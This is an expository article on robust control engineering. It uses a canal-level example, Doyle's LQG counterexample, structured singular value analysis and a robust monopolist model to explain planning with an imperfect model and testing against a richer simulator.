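# Robust control with an imperfect model: planning with a simple model and testing against a richer simulator

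## Planning with one model and being tested in another

Robust control is the branch of control engineering concerned with choosing good actions using a model that is wrong. Engineers named the problem, but it arises in many fields. A fisheries agency sets a catch quota with a rough model of the fish stock, a central bank sets an interest rate with a model of the economy, and the software in a walking robot chooses the next step with a model of the robot's body. The people who build these models know that they leave out most of the world.

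A common response is to work with two models. The decision rule uses a simple model to work out what to do. A richer model stands in for the world, and designers run the rule in it many times, score the results, and adjust the rule before anyone tries it on real fish or real money. Sometimes it is better to plan with the richer model too, but often the simple model does as well or better.

### The terms

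Take a stretch of canal whose water level should stay at a target. The *state* is whatever describes the situation at a given moment, here the number of centimetres by which the water stands above or below the target: x(t) at step t. The *action*, u(t), is what the operator can do about it, here the centimetres of water that a gate adds or removes. The *cost* is a number that grows as things go badly. The usual choice is x² added up over all steps, which treats too high and too low alike and punishes one big error more than several small ones. (People who work on reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, usually count a *reward* instead and try to make it large.)

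A *policy*, or decision rule, maps what the operator has observed to an action. "Remove half the excess at every reading" is a policy. Each action under it affects the next reading, which determines the next action, forming a *closed loop*. Opening the gate once for a precomputed time, without adjusting it after later readings, is *open-loop* control.

To find a good policy the operator needs some idea of what the gate does. The *planning model* supplies it. The simplest one for the canal is

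x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t),

so the next level is the present level plus whatever the gate adds. Under this model the best policy is obvious: u(t) = −x(t), remove the whole excess at once. From 10 cm too high, the level runs 10, 0, 0, 0 and the total cost is 100, all of it from the starting error. The best total future cost obtainable from each state, which theorists call the *value function*, is here just x².

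The *simulator* is the richer model. For a canal, it might include waves, leaks, a gate that sticks, and the time water takes to travel. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) classes a pendulum simulator that models only gravity as low-fidelity and one that adds friction and air resistance as high-fidelity. The policy receives only the readings that the real canal would supply. *Tuning* means adjusting a few parameters of the policy, such as the fraction of the excess to remove, until the cost in the simulator stops falling.

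Different fields use different names for the planning model and the simulator. Fisheries scientists call the simulator the operating model and the planning model the estimation model. Operations researchers call the simulator the base model and the planning model the lookahead model. Economists call the planning model the approximating model, and engineers whose controllers replan at every step call it the prediction model.

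More data will correct a planning model that has the right form but the wrong parameter values. It won't correct *misspecification*, where the model can't represent the true process with any parameter values. For example, a pendulum model with no friction term can't represent friction, whatever mass and length it uses. Many designers still plan as if their best estimate were exactly true, which is called *certainty equivalence*. This is provably optimal for a linear system with known parameters, a squared cost and random disturbances, but in other settings it is mostly a convenience. *Does Optimal Control Always Benefit from Better Prediction?* (Zeng, Yin and Yin, 2024) describes controllers for cars, traffic, robots and buildings whose designers treat the predictions as correct.

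### Why plan with the simpler model

People usually cite computing time first as the reason to plan with a simpler model. A policy that plans has to run its model many times before every action, and a policy that learns by trial and error may need millions of trials. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a policy for a soft robotic fish with one motor. A solver that resolves the flow around the tail would have been accurate but far too slow for that many trials, so they used a simulator with no wake, in which the force on the fish depends only on how fast its body is moving at that instant. This simulator serves as the planning model because the policy is trained in it. They then ran the policy in an outdoor pool without retuning it. The results were modest, but good for a policy trained without a wake. From 1.6 m away the fish came within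 4.5 cm of its target, and over the session it got within 5 cm in 11 of 22 trials with fixed targets and in 5 of 8 perturbed ones.

Computing time also limits a controller that searches for its next move in real time. *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control* (2026) reports tests in which the search ran inside an accurate physics simulator. Once the generator of candidate moves was fast, running and scoring the simulated moves took up most of the planning time. With a target of 50 milliseconds per decision, an ordinary search method failed on both familiar and new scenes. A learned generator of promising moves succeeded in most of the familiar scenes and all of the new ones, with almost the same amount of computation.

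*Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) describes a middle way for off-road vehicles. A small neural network learns a fast reduced model from driving records produced by a slow, detailed simulator. Policies train entirely in the reduced model and are then tested in the detailed simulator. Every policy passed this transfer test.

Data are the next reason, because a detailed model has more parameters and somebody has to find their values. Ben Recht, a control and machine learning researcher at Berkeley, notes in *Into the Waves* (2026), on the blog *arg min*, that the epidemic simulation behind Imperial College's March 2020 report on Covid-19 had over 900 parameters, almost all of them unknown. A 1979 RAND Corporation report by David Leinweber, recalled in Samuel Arbesman's newsletter *Cabinet of Wonders*, separated error of specification (the model leaves things out) from error of measurement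 (the numbers fed into it are off). Extra detail can reduce the specification error, but each new parameter adds its own measurement error.

Some parameters cannot be determined however much data there is. Suppose the canal's operator already removes half the excess at every step, u = −0.5x, and an engineer fits the model x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) to the records. The records only show the excess halving, which fits both a = 1, b = 1 (1 − 0.5 = 0.5) and a = 2, b = 3 (2 − 1.5 = 0.5). No quantity of such records can distinguish the two models, but their predictions differ sharply if the operator removes the whole excess. In the first model the level reaches its target at once, and in the second an excess of 10 swings between +10 and −10 forever. Recht (2026) gives the general version in *Reticulating Splines*, and points out that an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched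 on, for its own safety and everyone else's. Deliberate test signals would distinguish the models, but they are not always acceptable on a canal with boats in it.

A simple model can also be good enough because feedback corrects its errors. Suppose the gate moves b centimetres of water for every centimetre ordered, while the planning model assumes b = 1. Under u = −x the excess level follows x(t+1) = (1 − b)·x(t), which shrinks to zero for any b between 0 and 2. If the gate is half as strong as the model assumes, the excess halves at every step and the total cost is 133 instead of 100. An operator who ordered the same 10 cm in open loop, with no later corrections, would leave the canal 5 cm too high indefinitely. Recht's lecture post *Small World Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example with two systems. After a single push, one diverges and the other returns to zero, but under u = −x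 they behave identically.

Simple models are also easier to inspect. A fisherman's lawyer can argue about a quota rule that fits on one page, and a planner with a handful of parameters is easier to debug. Recht is sceptical of how far this goes, at least for optimal control, the theory of choosing actions that minimise a stated cost. In his view, optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor", and the robustness really comes from years of simulation and pilot projects.

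Some decision makers have to plan with an imperfect model. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a player who can hold an entire video game in mind with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is necessarily smaller than its world, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its hypotheses therefore do not include the true world, and several of the usual guarantees for learning from evidence no longer hold. The canal's simulator is also imperfect, since it runs on a computer much smaller than the world, but it is less wrong than the planning model, hopefully in ways that matter.

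### When the simple model is not enough

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest evidence on the other side. They trained two neural networks with the same architecture to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. One trained on a detailed model of their laboratory rig, and the other on a textbook model that ignores friction and some of the rotational energy and treats the dynamics as linear near the upright position. Both controllers balanced the pendulum in simulation. The one trained on the textbook model also did so when simulated on the detailed model, with nearly the same trajectory. On the real cart, the controller trained on the textbook model failed, while the other worked. The only hint of this was that the cart went slightly past its limit of 0.2 m from the centre of the track in the detailed simulation.

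Passing a test in a richer simulator is evidence but not proof that a controller will work. One reason is that models are usually compared by how they respond on their own, which may not show how they behave inside a feedback loop. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, uses an example from a textbook by Åström and Murray in which two systems respond almost identically on their own but very differently in a feedback loop. The JuliaControl software documentation gives the same warning on its page *When are two systems similar?*

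Optimisation makes matters worse because it exploits the places where a model overestimates performance. In the fish simulator, thrust depends on the speed of the tail, so a small fast flutter produces as much thrust as a large slow stroke. Training without restrictions therefore converges on the flutter, which was not expected to work as well in real water and which lay outside the conditions where Maloney and colleagues had fitted their fluid model. Limiting the motor's speed only led to a smaller and faster flutter. Capping the stroke frequency at the top of the range covered by their measurements worked. The policy could then use any gait within the region where the crude model was roughly right. After the pool trials, they also found that the simulated motor responded instantly while the real one lagged by about 14 milliseconds. The lag was shorter than the 20 milliseconds between the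 policy's commands, which may be part of why the fish tolerated it.

According to *Reticulating Splines*, "no one knows" how accurate the model has to be. A more detailed model isn't necessarily better. Recht mentions a result on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion, updated at a low rate, did just as well as a more accurate one. In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, Recht (2026) discusses Jay Forrester's computer models of cities and world population from around 1970, and points out that where small changes have surprising consequences, one poor modelling choice can too. A model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and designers usually can't tell in advance which places those are.

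### Two jobs for a simulator

People also disagree about fidelity because they want different things from a simulator. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (reinforcement learning), Jiang (2025) describes a conversation about tuning a wireless network in which the two speakers meant different things by "simulator". Jiang proposed building one first, and the collaborator objected that modelling how radio beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself.

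The collaborator had in mind what Jiang calls a "digital twin", a near replica of the real system in which designers train the policy they will deploy. It has to be accurate because its errors carry over into the policy. Jiang wanted a "vibe simulator", a simple model for checking a whole procedure, from data collection through learning to evaluation. The designers discard the policy trained there and run the procedure again on data from the real system. Such a simulator needs only the essential dynamics, but it must reproduce the constraints of the real situation. If the real network will only ever yield a fixed set of old records, the procedure must also be limited to a fixed set of old records in the simulator.

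Jiang uses the distinction to explain an old dispute over Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge by resetting the game to positions it had already reached. The dispute was over whether this was cheating. Resets are legitimate if the simulator accurately reproduces the system you care about, but not if it stands in for a real system that can't be rewound.

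When a designer plans with one model and tunes in a simulator, the simulator serves partly as a twin and partly as a stand-in. As with a twin, the designer takes a few numbers from the simulator into the real world, but most of the policy still comes from the planning model, so the simulator's errors have fewer ways to affect it. As with a stand-in, the designer also uses the simulator to test whether the planning method deserves any trust.

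The natural test of a stand-in model is whether it ranks policies correctly. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning, a simulator's fidelity should be measured by how well policies trained in it perform once deployed, not by how well it predicts a fixed set of data. *PrimeSim* (2026) applies a related test to a learned model of robot manipulation. It ran eight policies from the same 300 starting positions inside the learned model. In an established physics simulator, their success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The learned model ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A rival learned model followed the general trend but underrated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. Such errors are a serious flaw in a model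 meant for choosing among good policies.

### The canal with a delay

In the canal example, the planning model is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the planned move is u = −x. If the simulator differs only in that the water takes a step to arrive, its equation is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−1). The two are hard to tell apart in open loop, because adding one centimetre raises the level by one centimetre in both, but a step later in the simulator.

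In the simulator, each planned move takes effect one step late. The operator sees 10 and removes 10, still sees 10 because the first removal has not taken effect yet, and removes 10 again. The level goes 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 and repeats this cycle forever. The same policy tolerated a gate at half strength or nearly double strength, but it never settles with a one-step delay.

Scoring the policy in its own planning model would not have revealed this. The policy's cost there is 100, the lowest possible, because it was chosen to minimize cost in that model. Such a test can catch programming errors, but it cannot reveal what the model leaves out. It also makes the policy look better than it is, because the search for the lowest cost selects both good actions and actions that look good only because of the model's mistakes.

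A crude repair is to apply only a fraction θ of the planned move, u = −θx, and to tune θ in the simulator. The level then follows x(t+1) = x(t) − θ·x(t−1). Write S for the sum of all the x(t)², and C for the sum of the products x(t)·x(t+1) of neighbouring levels. Multiplying the equation by x(t) and adding over all steps gives C = S − θC, so C = S/(1+θ). Squaring it and adding gives S − 100 = S + θ²S − 2θC. Put the two together and the cost is

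S = 100(1+θ) / (θ(1−θ)(2+θ)).

The cost grows without bound as θ approaches 0, where the rule makes no move, and as θ approaches 1, where cycling starts. Its lowest value is about 239, near θ = 0.465. The ranking is reversed in the planning model, where the tuned rule has a cost of 140 and the full move has a cost of 100.

A designer could instead include the delay in the planning model. The level at the next step will be x(t) + u(t−1), so the best action is to cancel that amount with u(t) = −x(t) − u(t−1). The level then goes 10, 10, 0, 0, and the cost is 200. No rule can do better in the simulator, because no action can change the first two readings. The planning model with the delay does much better in this test, which would settle the choice if the simulator matched the real system exactly.

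Suppose the real delay is two steps. Substituting x(t) = zᵗ into a rule gives an equation for z, and the level settles if every root has size below 1. For the simple rule under a delay of k steps, this requires θ < 2cos(kπ/(2k+1)), which is 1 for one step, 0.618 for two and 0.445 for three. The tuned value of 0.465 is below the limit for two steps, so the rule still works, at a cost of about 549. The better-informed rule gives z³ − z + 1 = 0, which has a root at −1.32, so its errors eventually change sign and grow by about a third at every step. The errors in cm are 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, −10, 0, −10, 10, −10, 20, −20, 30, and by step 20 the level is 280 cm too high.

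The table gives the total cost of each rule under each delay.

| Rule | No delay (planning model) | One step (simulator) | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planned move, θ = 1 | 100 | cycles for ever | diverges | diverges |
| Tuned in the simulator, θ = 0.465 | 140 | 239 | 549 | diverges |
| Cautious, θ = 0.21 | 266 | 330 | 416 | 540 |
| Plans with a one-step delay | diverges | 200 | diverges | cycles for ever |
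| Best possible for that delay | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

The rule that plans with a one-step delay works only if the delay is exactly one step. It fails even when the water arrives sooner than expected, because it keeps allowing for a move that has already taken effect. The tuned rule stays stable with a two-step delay because its corrections are small. With a three-step delay it becomes unstable, because its gain of 0.465 is just over the limit of 0.445. The swings then grow by only about one per cent a step, so an operator might not worry about them for quite a while.

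The cautious value, θ = 0.21, is roughly the *worst-case* choice, the one that gives the best result under the least favourable delay if any delay up to three steps is possible. It gives up 91 points in the simulator but still works in every column. Roboticists get a similar effect by randomly varying the simulator between training runs. Both approaches require a designer to suspect a longer delay, and a simulator with a one-step delay would have given no reason to.

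## An optimal controller that a one per cent error makes unstable

The canal rule that planned with a one-step delay was the best possible rule for that delay, but it failed for the other delays tried. Control engineers of the 1960s and 1970s had a general recipe for producing rules that are optimal for their planning model, called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. The planning model is linear, so the state's rate of change is a weighted sum of the state and the action. The cost is quadratic, and the disturbances to the state and the sensor readings are Gaussian, meaning they follow the bell curve.

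Sensors usually report only part of the state, so an LQG controller has two parts. A *Kalman filter* estimates the full state by running a copy of the planning model alongside the real system and correcting it by a fixed multiple of the difference between the predicted and actual readings. A *feedback gain* then multiplies the estimated state to give the action. The engineer can design the gain as if the state were known exactly, and the filter without considering the cost function, and the combined controller is still optimal for the model.

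*Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides from Lund, lists the attractions of optimal control: a computer could do the design, the method handled many inputs and outputs at once, and engineers could use it to find the best performance they could hope for. The space programme and aircraft designers adopted it, partly because they often had good models.

Engineers also hoped that the controller would be robust. They measure the robustness of a loop by its *stability margins*. The gain margin is the smallest change in the loop's amplification that makes it unstable, and the phase margin is the smallest extra lag that does so, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle. When sensors measure the whole state, the optimal feedback gain has guaranteed margins for every system. The loop stays stable if the amplification falls to half its assumed value or rises without limit, and it tolerates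 60 degrees of lag. It seemed reasonable to expect similar guarantees when a Kalman filter supplied the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), which John Doyle wrote while working for Honeywell and whose whole abstract reads "There are none," showed that the combination of optimal feedback and a Kalman filter has no guaranteed margins.

### Doyle's counterexample

The plant (the engineers' word for the system under control) has two state variables and one sensor:

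dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The action is u, the reading is y, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. Without control, the state grows exponentially. In matrix form, the system has A = [[1,1],[0,1]], B = (0,1) and C = (1,0). The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁+x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on errors relative to effort.

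The optimal controller takes the action u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates of x₁ and x₂, and f = 2+√(4+q). The filter adds d times the actual reading minus the predicted one to the rate of change of each estimate, with d = 2+√(4+σ). The formulas for f and d have the same form because the estimation and control problems are symmetric in this example.

Now suppose the real actuator multiplies every command by m, while the filter's copy of the model still has 1. The real state and the estimated state together make a system of four numbers, which evolves as a mix of terms e^(st), where s solves

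s⁴ + (d+f−4)s³ + (df−2d−2f+6)s² + (d+f−4+2(m−1)df)s + 1+(1−m)df = 0.

The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part, and this requires every coefficient to be positive. Only the last two contain m, which gives

1 + (1−m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m−1)df > 0.

If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 2+√64 = 10 and df = 100. The left-hand condition becomes m < 1.01, so an actuator one per cent stronger than the model's puts the loop on the edge of instability, and any stronger actuator makes it unstable. The right-hand condition becomes m > 0.92, and the full set of stability conditions raises this lower limit to about 0.93.

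The upper limit on m comes from signals that hardly change. A trip round the loop multiplies such a signal by m·df/(1+df), which is 100/101 when m = 1. At m = 1.01 the multiplier is exactly 1, so an offset sustains itself. With an actuator 2% too strong, errors double only about every 16 time units, whereas without any control they nearly triple every time unit.

Full-state feedback with the same gain has the characteristic equation s² + (fm−2)s + 1 = 0, so it is stable for every m above 2/f, which is 0.2 here. The instability comes from the filter, which predicts the effect of each command with the wrong m. Its estimates are therefore off by an amount that depends on the command, and the next command depends on those estimates.

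Asking for better performance on the model makes this worse:

| q = σ | f = d | Full-state feedback is stable for | LQG is stable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | m above 0.50 | m from 0.924 to 1.0625 |
| 1 | 4.24 | m above 0.47 | m from 0.921 to 1.056 |
| 60 | 10 | m above 0.20 | m from 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 2,300 | 50 | m above 0.04 | m from 0.981 to 1.0004 |

This happens because the cost penalises only the sum x₁+x₂. With f = 10, the design corrects errors in that sum at a rate of about 8 per time unit. An error in which x₁ and x₂ nearly cancel adds almost nothing to the cost, and the design lets it decay at a rate of only 0.13. Raising q and σ speeds up the fast correction and slows the other one, until a tiny change in m is enough to make the slowly decaying error grow instead. Engineers at the time often raised both on purpose, hoping for a less sensitive loop. The blog post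 *no gain margins lqg* (2017) works through the algebra with d = f = 10,000, where a gain one part in a million too high makes the loop unstable.

### Was the plant to blame?

This plant isn't inherently hard to control. In *doyle counterexample*, a letter to Doyle, Skogestad tried a PID controller on it, a type widely used in industry that responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The loop stayed stable with the gain cut to a third or raised without limit, and it had a phase margin of 46 degrees. By contrast, LQG with Doyle's disturbance can't tolerate a gain increase of more than 6.25%, whatever q and σ the designer picks.

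Skogestad suspected that the fragility came from the disturbance, which in Doyle's model hits both state variables equally. He redesigned the filter for a disturbance that enters only x₂, where the action also enters, and then raised the disturbance's strength, σ. At σ = 1 the loop tolerated gains from 0.908 to 1.08, which is still poor. At σ = 10⁶ the range was 0.517 to 6.05, and at 10¹² it was 0.474 to 167, nearly the same as with full-state feedback. Assuming a huge disturbance at the actuator makes the filter rely on the sensor and discount its prediction of the command's effect. The designer adds this fictitious disturbance to the planning model to compensate for a gain error that the model can't represent, and accepts worse performance on the stated objective.

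Skogestad also wondered whether the problem had mostly gone away because engineers choose sensible weights. LQG is still used in model predictive control, which replans at every step, and Skogestad complains that most stability proofs for such controllers assume perfect measurement of every state.

Fragile optimal controllers are still a problem at LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (MacMillan and McCuller, 2026) computed LQG controllers for one of the loops that keep LIGO's mirrors aligned. All of them had phase margins below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. An interferometer drifts, so a controller with such a small margin would not keep it running for long. To fix this, the paper keeps the LQG cost but caps the loop's peak amplification.

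### Model error as an unknown block

Doyle's example had one wrong number. A more general approach, which Doyle did much to develop, is to write the real system as the planning model G plus an error that nobody can specify beyond its size:

real system = G·(1 + WΔ).

Δ is a block in the loop diagram and can be any stable system with a gain below 1 at every frequency. W is the designer's estimate of how wrong the model could be at each frequency, and it usually grows with frequency because models tend to miss fast behaviour.

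A signal that leaves the block goes round the rest of the loop and returns to the block multiplied by −WT, where T = GK/(1+GK) and K is the controller. If |WT| is at most 1 at every frequency, the signal shrinks on each trip and the loop stays stable for every allowed Δ. This bound on |WT| is the *small-gain condition*, and it is also necessary for stability under every allowed Δ. If |WT| exceeds 1 at some frequency, there is an allowed Δ, such as a gain followed by a delay, that returns the signal exactly as it left, so that it oscillates forever. In Doyle's loop with f = d = 10, T is largest for constant signals, where it equals df = 100. The condition therefore guarantees stability only for errors below 1%. That is the true limit for a gain that is too high, but the loop tolerates a gain that is up to 7% too low.

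NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, applies this test to two controllers for the plant 5/(s+2). The model error is 10% at low frequencies and passes 100% at about 20 radians per second. The slower controller works up to about 6 radians per second, and its |WT| peaks at 0.3, so it could tolerate more than three times the assumed error. The faster one works up to 30 radians per second, where the model is off by 150%, and its |WT| peaks at 1.4. It fails the test, although its phase margin of 76 degrees looks excellent. The lecture then constructs an error, at 70% of the allowed size, that makes the faster controller's loop oscillate. Engineers can add this error to a detailed simulator, which is a more targeted test than running the simulator unmodified.

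The largest amplification over all frequencies is the *H-infinity norm*, written ‖WT‖∞. *H-infinity control* chooses the controller that minimises a norm of this kind, whereas LQG minimises an average over frequencies and can leave a tall, narrow peak. Doyle and colleagues (1989) presented both methods in one framework.

Some of the peak is unavoidable. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that a person balancing a stick while watching its upper part must amplify errors of vision by at least e^(τp) at some frequency, where τ is the reaction delay and p is the rate at which the stick falls. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is about 2.6 for a light stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.7 for one of 25 centimetres, which is why short sticks are harder to balance. Doyle's plant has no delay, so the same formula gives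 a minimum of only 1, and the peak of 100 came from the design of the LQG controller.

### Two harmless errors that are fatal together

Most real systems have several actuators, and the obvious test is to vary each one in turn. Doyle had a 1978 example against that too, a simplified spinning satellite with two actuators, which NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) retells. Suppose the actuators have gains f₁ and f₂ where the model has 1 and 1. With the lecture's matrices, the closed loop follows

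s² + (f₁+f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1−f₁)(1−f₂) = 0.

If f₂ = 1, the last product vanishes and the loop is stable for any positive f₁. The same is true with f₁ and f₂ swapped, so each actuator on its own has an unlimited gain margin. But with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1 the constant term is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the loop is unstable. Testing the actuators one at a time never reveals this, because the destabilising term is a product of the two errors. Two errors in the same direction are harmless because their product is positive.

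Random testing isn't much better. If a designer drew both gains at random within 10% of their assumed values, only about one draw in 40,000 would give an unstable pair. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, find that the satellite tolerates errors of only about 5% once they can also occur at the outputs.

For several channels, the small-gain condition uses the largest *singular value* of a matrix (the most it can stretch any vector) in place of the amplification. This condition detects the satellite's problem, but it allows Δ to be any matrix, including errors that leak from one channel to another, even when such leaks may be physically impossible. The *structured singular value*, written μ, lets the designer specify what form the errors can take. For a loop matrix M, 1/μ is the size of the smallest error of the permitted form that makes I − MΔ singular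 (where I is the identity matrix), at which point the loop loses stability.

How large an error a loop can tolerate depends heavily on the error's form. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, gives a matrix for which the loop tolerates an error of size 2 if the same error multiplies every channel, but only 0.004 if the error can be any matrix. In NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025), a plant with a strong feed from its second input to its first output stays stable under almost any gain errors in its two actuators, even simultaneous ones, but an error of size 0.196 that leaks the first command into the second actuator destabilises it. The lecture leaves the engineer to judge whether such a leak is realistic, because the mathematics can't settle that.

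Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for large problems, as *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes. Engineers instead compute an upper and a lower bound. To get the upper bound, they rescale the channels in ways that leave the form of the error unchanged, and find the rescaling that makes the largest singular value as small as possible. The two bounds are often close, and in one of NASA's examples they place the margin between 2.213 and 2.217. Designers can also search for the controller with the smallest peak μ, which is called μ-synthesis. *dkpy* (2025) is an open Python tool for this.

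### What the guarantee costs

Like the cautious canal rule, a controller built for a whole set of systems usually does worse on the most likely one. Recht's *Reticulating Splines* says people hate robust control because its policies are conservative. Someone has to choose the size of W, which determines how conservative the controller is. If W is too small, the guarantee doesn't cover the real system, and if it is too large, the controller will barely act, or no controller will pass the robustness test.

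Careless use of the small-gain condition adds to its conservatism. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) criticises studies of power grids that apply the condition to a loop in which both halves are known. The condition is meant for loops with one unknown half. When both are known, one can check directly whether the loop is stable.

The analysis can show that a cautious design gives up little, though. Another of NASA's examples is a plant that resonates at 13 radians per second with hardly any damping. One controller is slow and filters out all fast signals. The other is twice as fast and has a notch, a filter that blocks the resonance at the frequency the model predicts. The notch controller has the better phase margin, 65 degrees against 55. But if the frequency and damping of the resonance are uncertain by 20%, the notch controller is stable only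 for errors up to 3.7%, while the slow one tolerates 63%, because the notch relies on the planning model having the right resonant frequency.

When engineers can't say in advance how wrong a model might be, they may be able to estimate a bound from data. Recht's *Coarse-ID Control* (2018) describes a method that fits a rough model, estimates how far off it might be, and designs a controller for the worst system within that distance. The test case was an invented data centre with three server racks that heat each other and keep getting hotter if uncooled. Controllers designed as if the fitted model were exact often failed to stabilise the system, because the model could wrongly show a rack cooling itself. The robust controllers did much better, even though their error bound was only an estimate. Recht still conceded that treating the model as exact seems to work quite well in industry.

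*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that if the model error ε is small enough, the extra cost of treating the model as exact grows only as ε², so halving the error cuts the extra cost to a quarter. This is compatible with Doyle's result because how small ε must be depends on the system, and for Doyle's plant with large q and σ it must be very small.

### Learned controllers have the same weakness

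A program that learns a controller by trial and error approaches the same controller if it minimises the same objective, even though it never writes down a Kalman filter. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) uses a version of Doyle's plant that acts in steps of a tenth of a second. The optimal controller keeps this plant stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007, with a phase margin of 0.07 degrees. More training in a simulator with a perfect actuator would bring a learner closer to that controller.

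In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a lower limit on the extra cost, above the optimum, of any method that learns a linear controller from recorded data. The limit is the sensitivity of the cost to model errors, divided by how much information the data contain about the model. In a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant, they reduce the penalty on control action and the sensor noise together, which makes the optimal controller more aggressive. When both are cut to a hundredth, a learner needs about a thousand times as much data to reach the same extra cost, even though the optimal cost hardly changes. Surprisingly, better sensors make learning harder, which is the same effect as in the table above.

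The problem also appears in two variants of the example. In one, the plant is stable on its own and sensitivity grows in the same way, so the problem isn't confined to unstable systems. In the other, the controller has access to the whole state, but its gain margin still shrinks towards zero. The guaranteed margins of full-state feedback apply to controllers that act continuously, not to digital controllers that act at intervals.

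Lee and colleagues find that no method can do better than certainty equivalence when there is enough data and the model has the right form, but that this no longer holds when the model is misspecified. In their example, an engineer fixes one actuator coefficient at 1+ε when it is really 1, and fits the other from records. The fitted coefficient is correct in the long run, but the extra cost settles at about ε² times the sensitivity, and the sensitivity grows without limit as the design becomes more aggressive.

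*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) applies the unknown block to a neural network controller. It places the block on the input of a simulated pendulum, so the real torque can differ from the commanded torque by up to a set fraction. A verification program proves that the network keeps the pendulum stable for every such error, from any starting angle and speed within a certain region. Even before the adversarial training, this region was 7.6 times as large as one from an older method. It was smaller than the region the program could certify for a performance guarantee on the pendulum without the unknown block, because the proof had to hold for every allowed torque error.

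## A monopolist who distrusts the demand model

Control engineers allow for model error by attaching an unknown block of limited size to the planning model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent extended this idea to decisions under random shocks, where the planner doubts a probability distribution and wants a rule that still works under nearby distributions. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robustness* applies the method to a monopolist that doesn't fully trust its demand curve.

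### The planning model

The firm sells y units per period at a price of 100 − 0.5y + d. The disturbance d shifts demand and follows

d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) + 0.05·w(t+1),

where w is a random shock from the standard bell curve. Each unit costs 2 to make. Changing output by u units from one period to the next costs 25u², so the profit in a period is

98y − 0.5y² + dy − 25u².

The firm discounts profits by 5% a period. If adjustment were free, it would immediately produce 98 units and charge 51. With the adjustment cost, the best rule is u = 0.110·(98 − y) + 0.064·d, which closes about a ninth of the gap between output and 98 each period. Starting from no output and d = 0, the firm earns about 64,900 in total discounted profit.

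### An opponent who pays for every distortion

Now suppose that the firm suspects the equation for d. QuantEcon adds an imaginary opponent who chooses w to hurt the firm, and who pays a price θ for each unit of w². Write J(x) for the firm's total future loss (profit with the sign reversed) from the state x = (1, y, d). The robust Bellman equation is

J(x) = min over u, max over w, of { loss now + β·[J(next state) − θw²] },

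with β = 0.95. An ordinary Bellman equation, which defines the value function by splitting the future into the next step and everything after it, has the same form without the opponent.

The solution takes a few steps of algebra. The loss is quadratic, so J(x) = x'Px for some matrix P (x' is x written as a row). Let z = Ax + Bu be the next state that the planning model predicts, and let C be the column that says where shocks enter, which here is only the equation for d. The opponent then maximises (z + Cw)'P(z + Cw) − θw². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

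w = (θ − C'PC)⁻¹ C'Pz.

Putting this back into the opponent's objective leaves z'D(P)z, where

D(P) = P + PC(θ − C'PC)⁻¹C'P.

So the opponent only replaces P with a larger matrix D(P), which raises the cost of any state that bad shocks can make worse. The firm then solves its ordinary problem using D(P), which gives the rule u = −Fx with F = (Q + βB'D(P)B)⁻¹βB'D(P)A, where Q = 25 is the adjustment cost. Substituting this rule gives a new P, and a computer repeats these steps until P stops changing.

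The formula works only if θ is larger than C'PC. Below that breakdown point, the opponent can do unlimited harm because the harm grows faster than the penalty on the opponent. Without discounting, the rule at the edge of breakdown is the H-infinity controller from the previous section.

QuantEcon sets θ = 0.02. The robust rule is then u = 0.146·(44.6 − y) + 0.048·d, so the firm aims to produce less than half as many units as before. If demand never shifts, it ends up charging about 78. The firm produces less because profit includes the term dy, so a fall in demand reduces profit in proportion to output.

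The table shows each rule's total profit when every shock is shifted down by the same number of standard deviations. The size of the distortion is the discounted sum of w².

| Push on every shock | Size of the distortion | Eventual fall in the demand price | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 64,900 | 48,300 |
| 20 | 7,600 | 10 | 54,600 | 41,700 |
| 50 | 47,500 | 25 | 40,500 | 32,800 |
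| 100 | 190,000 | 50 | 20,300 | 20,300 |
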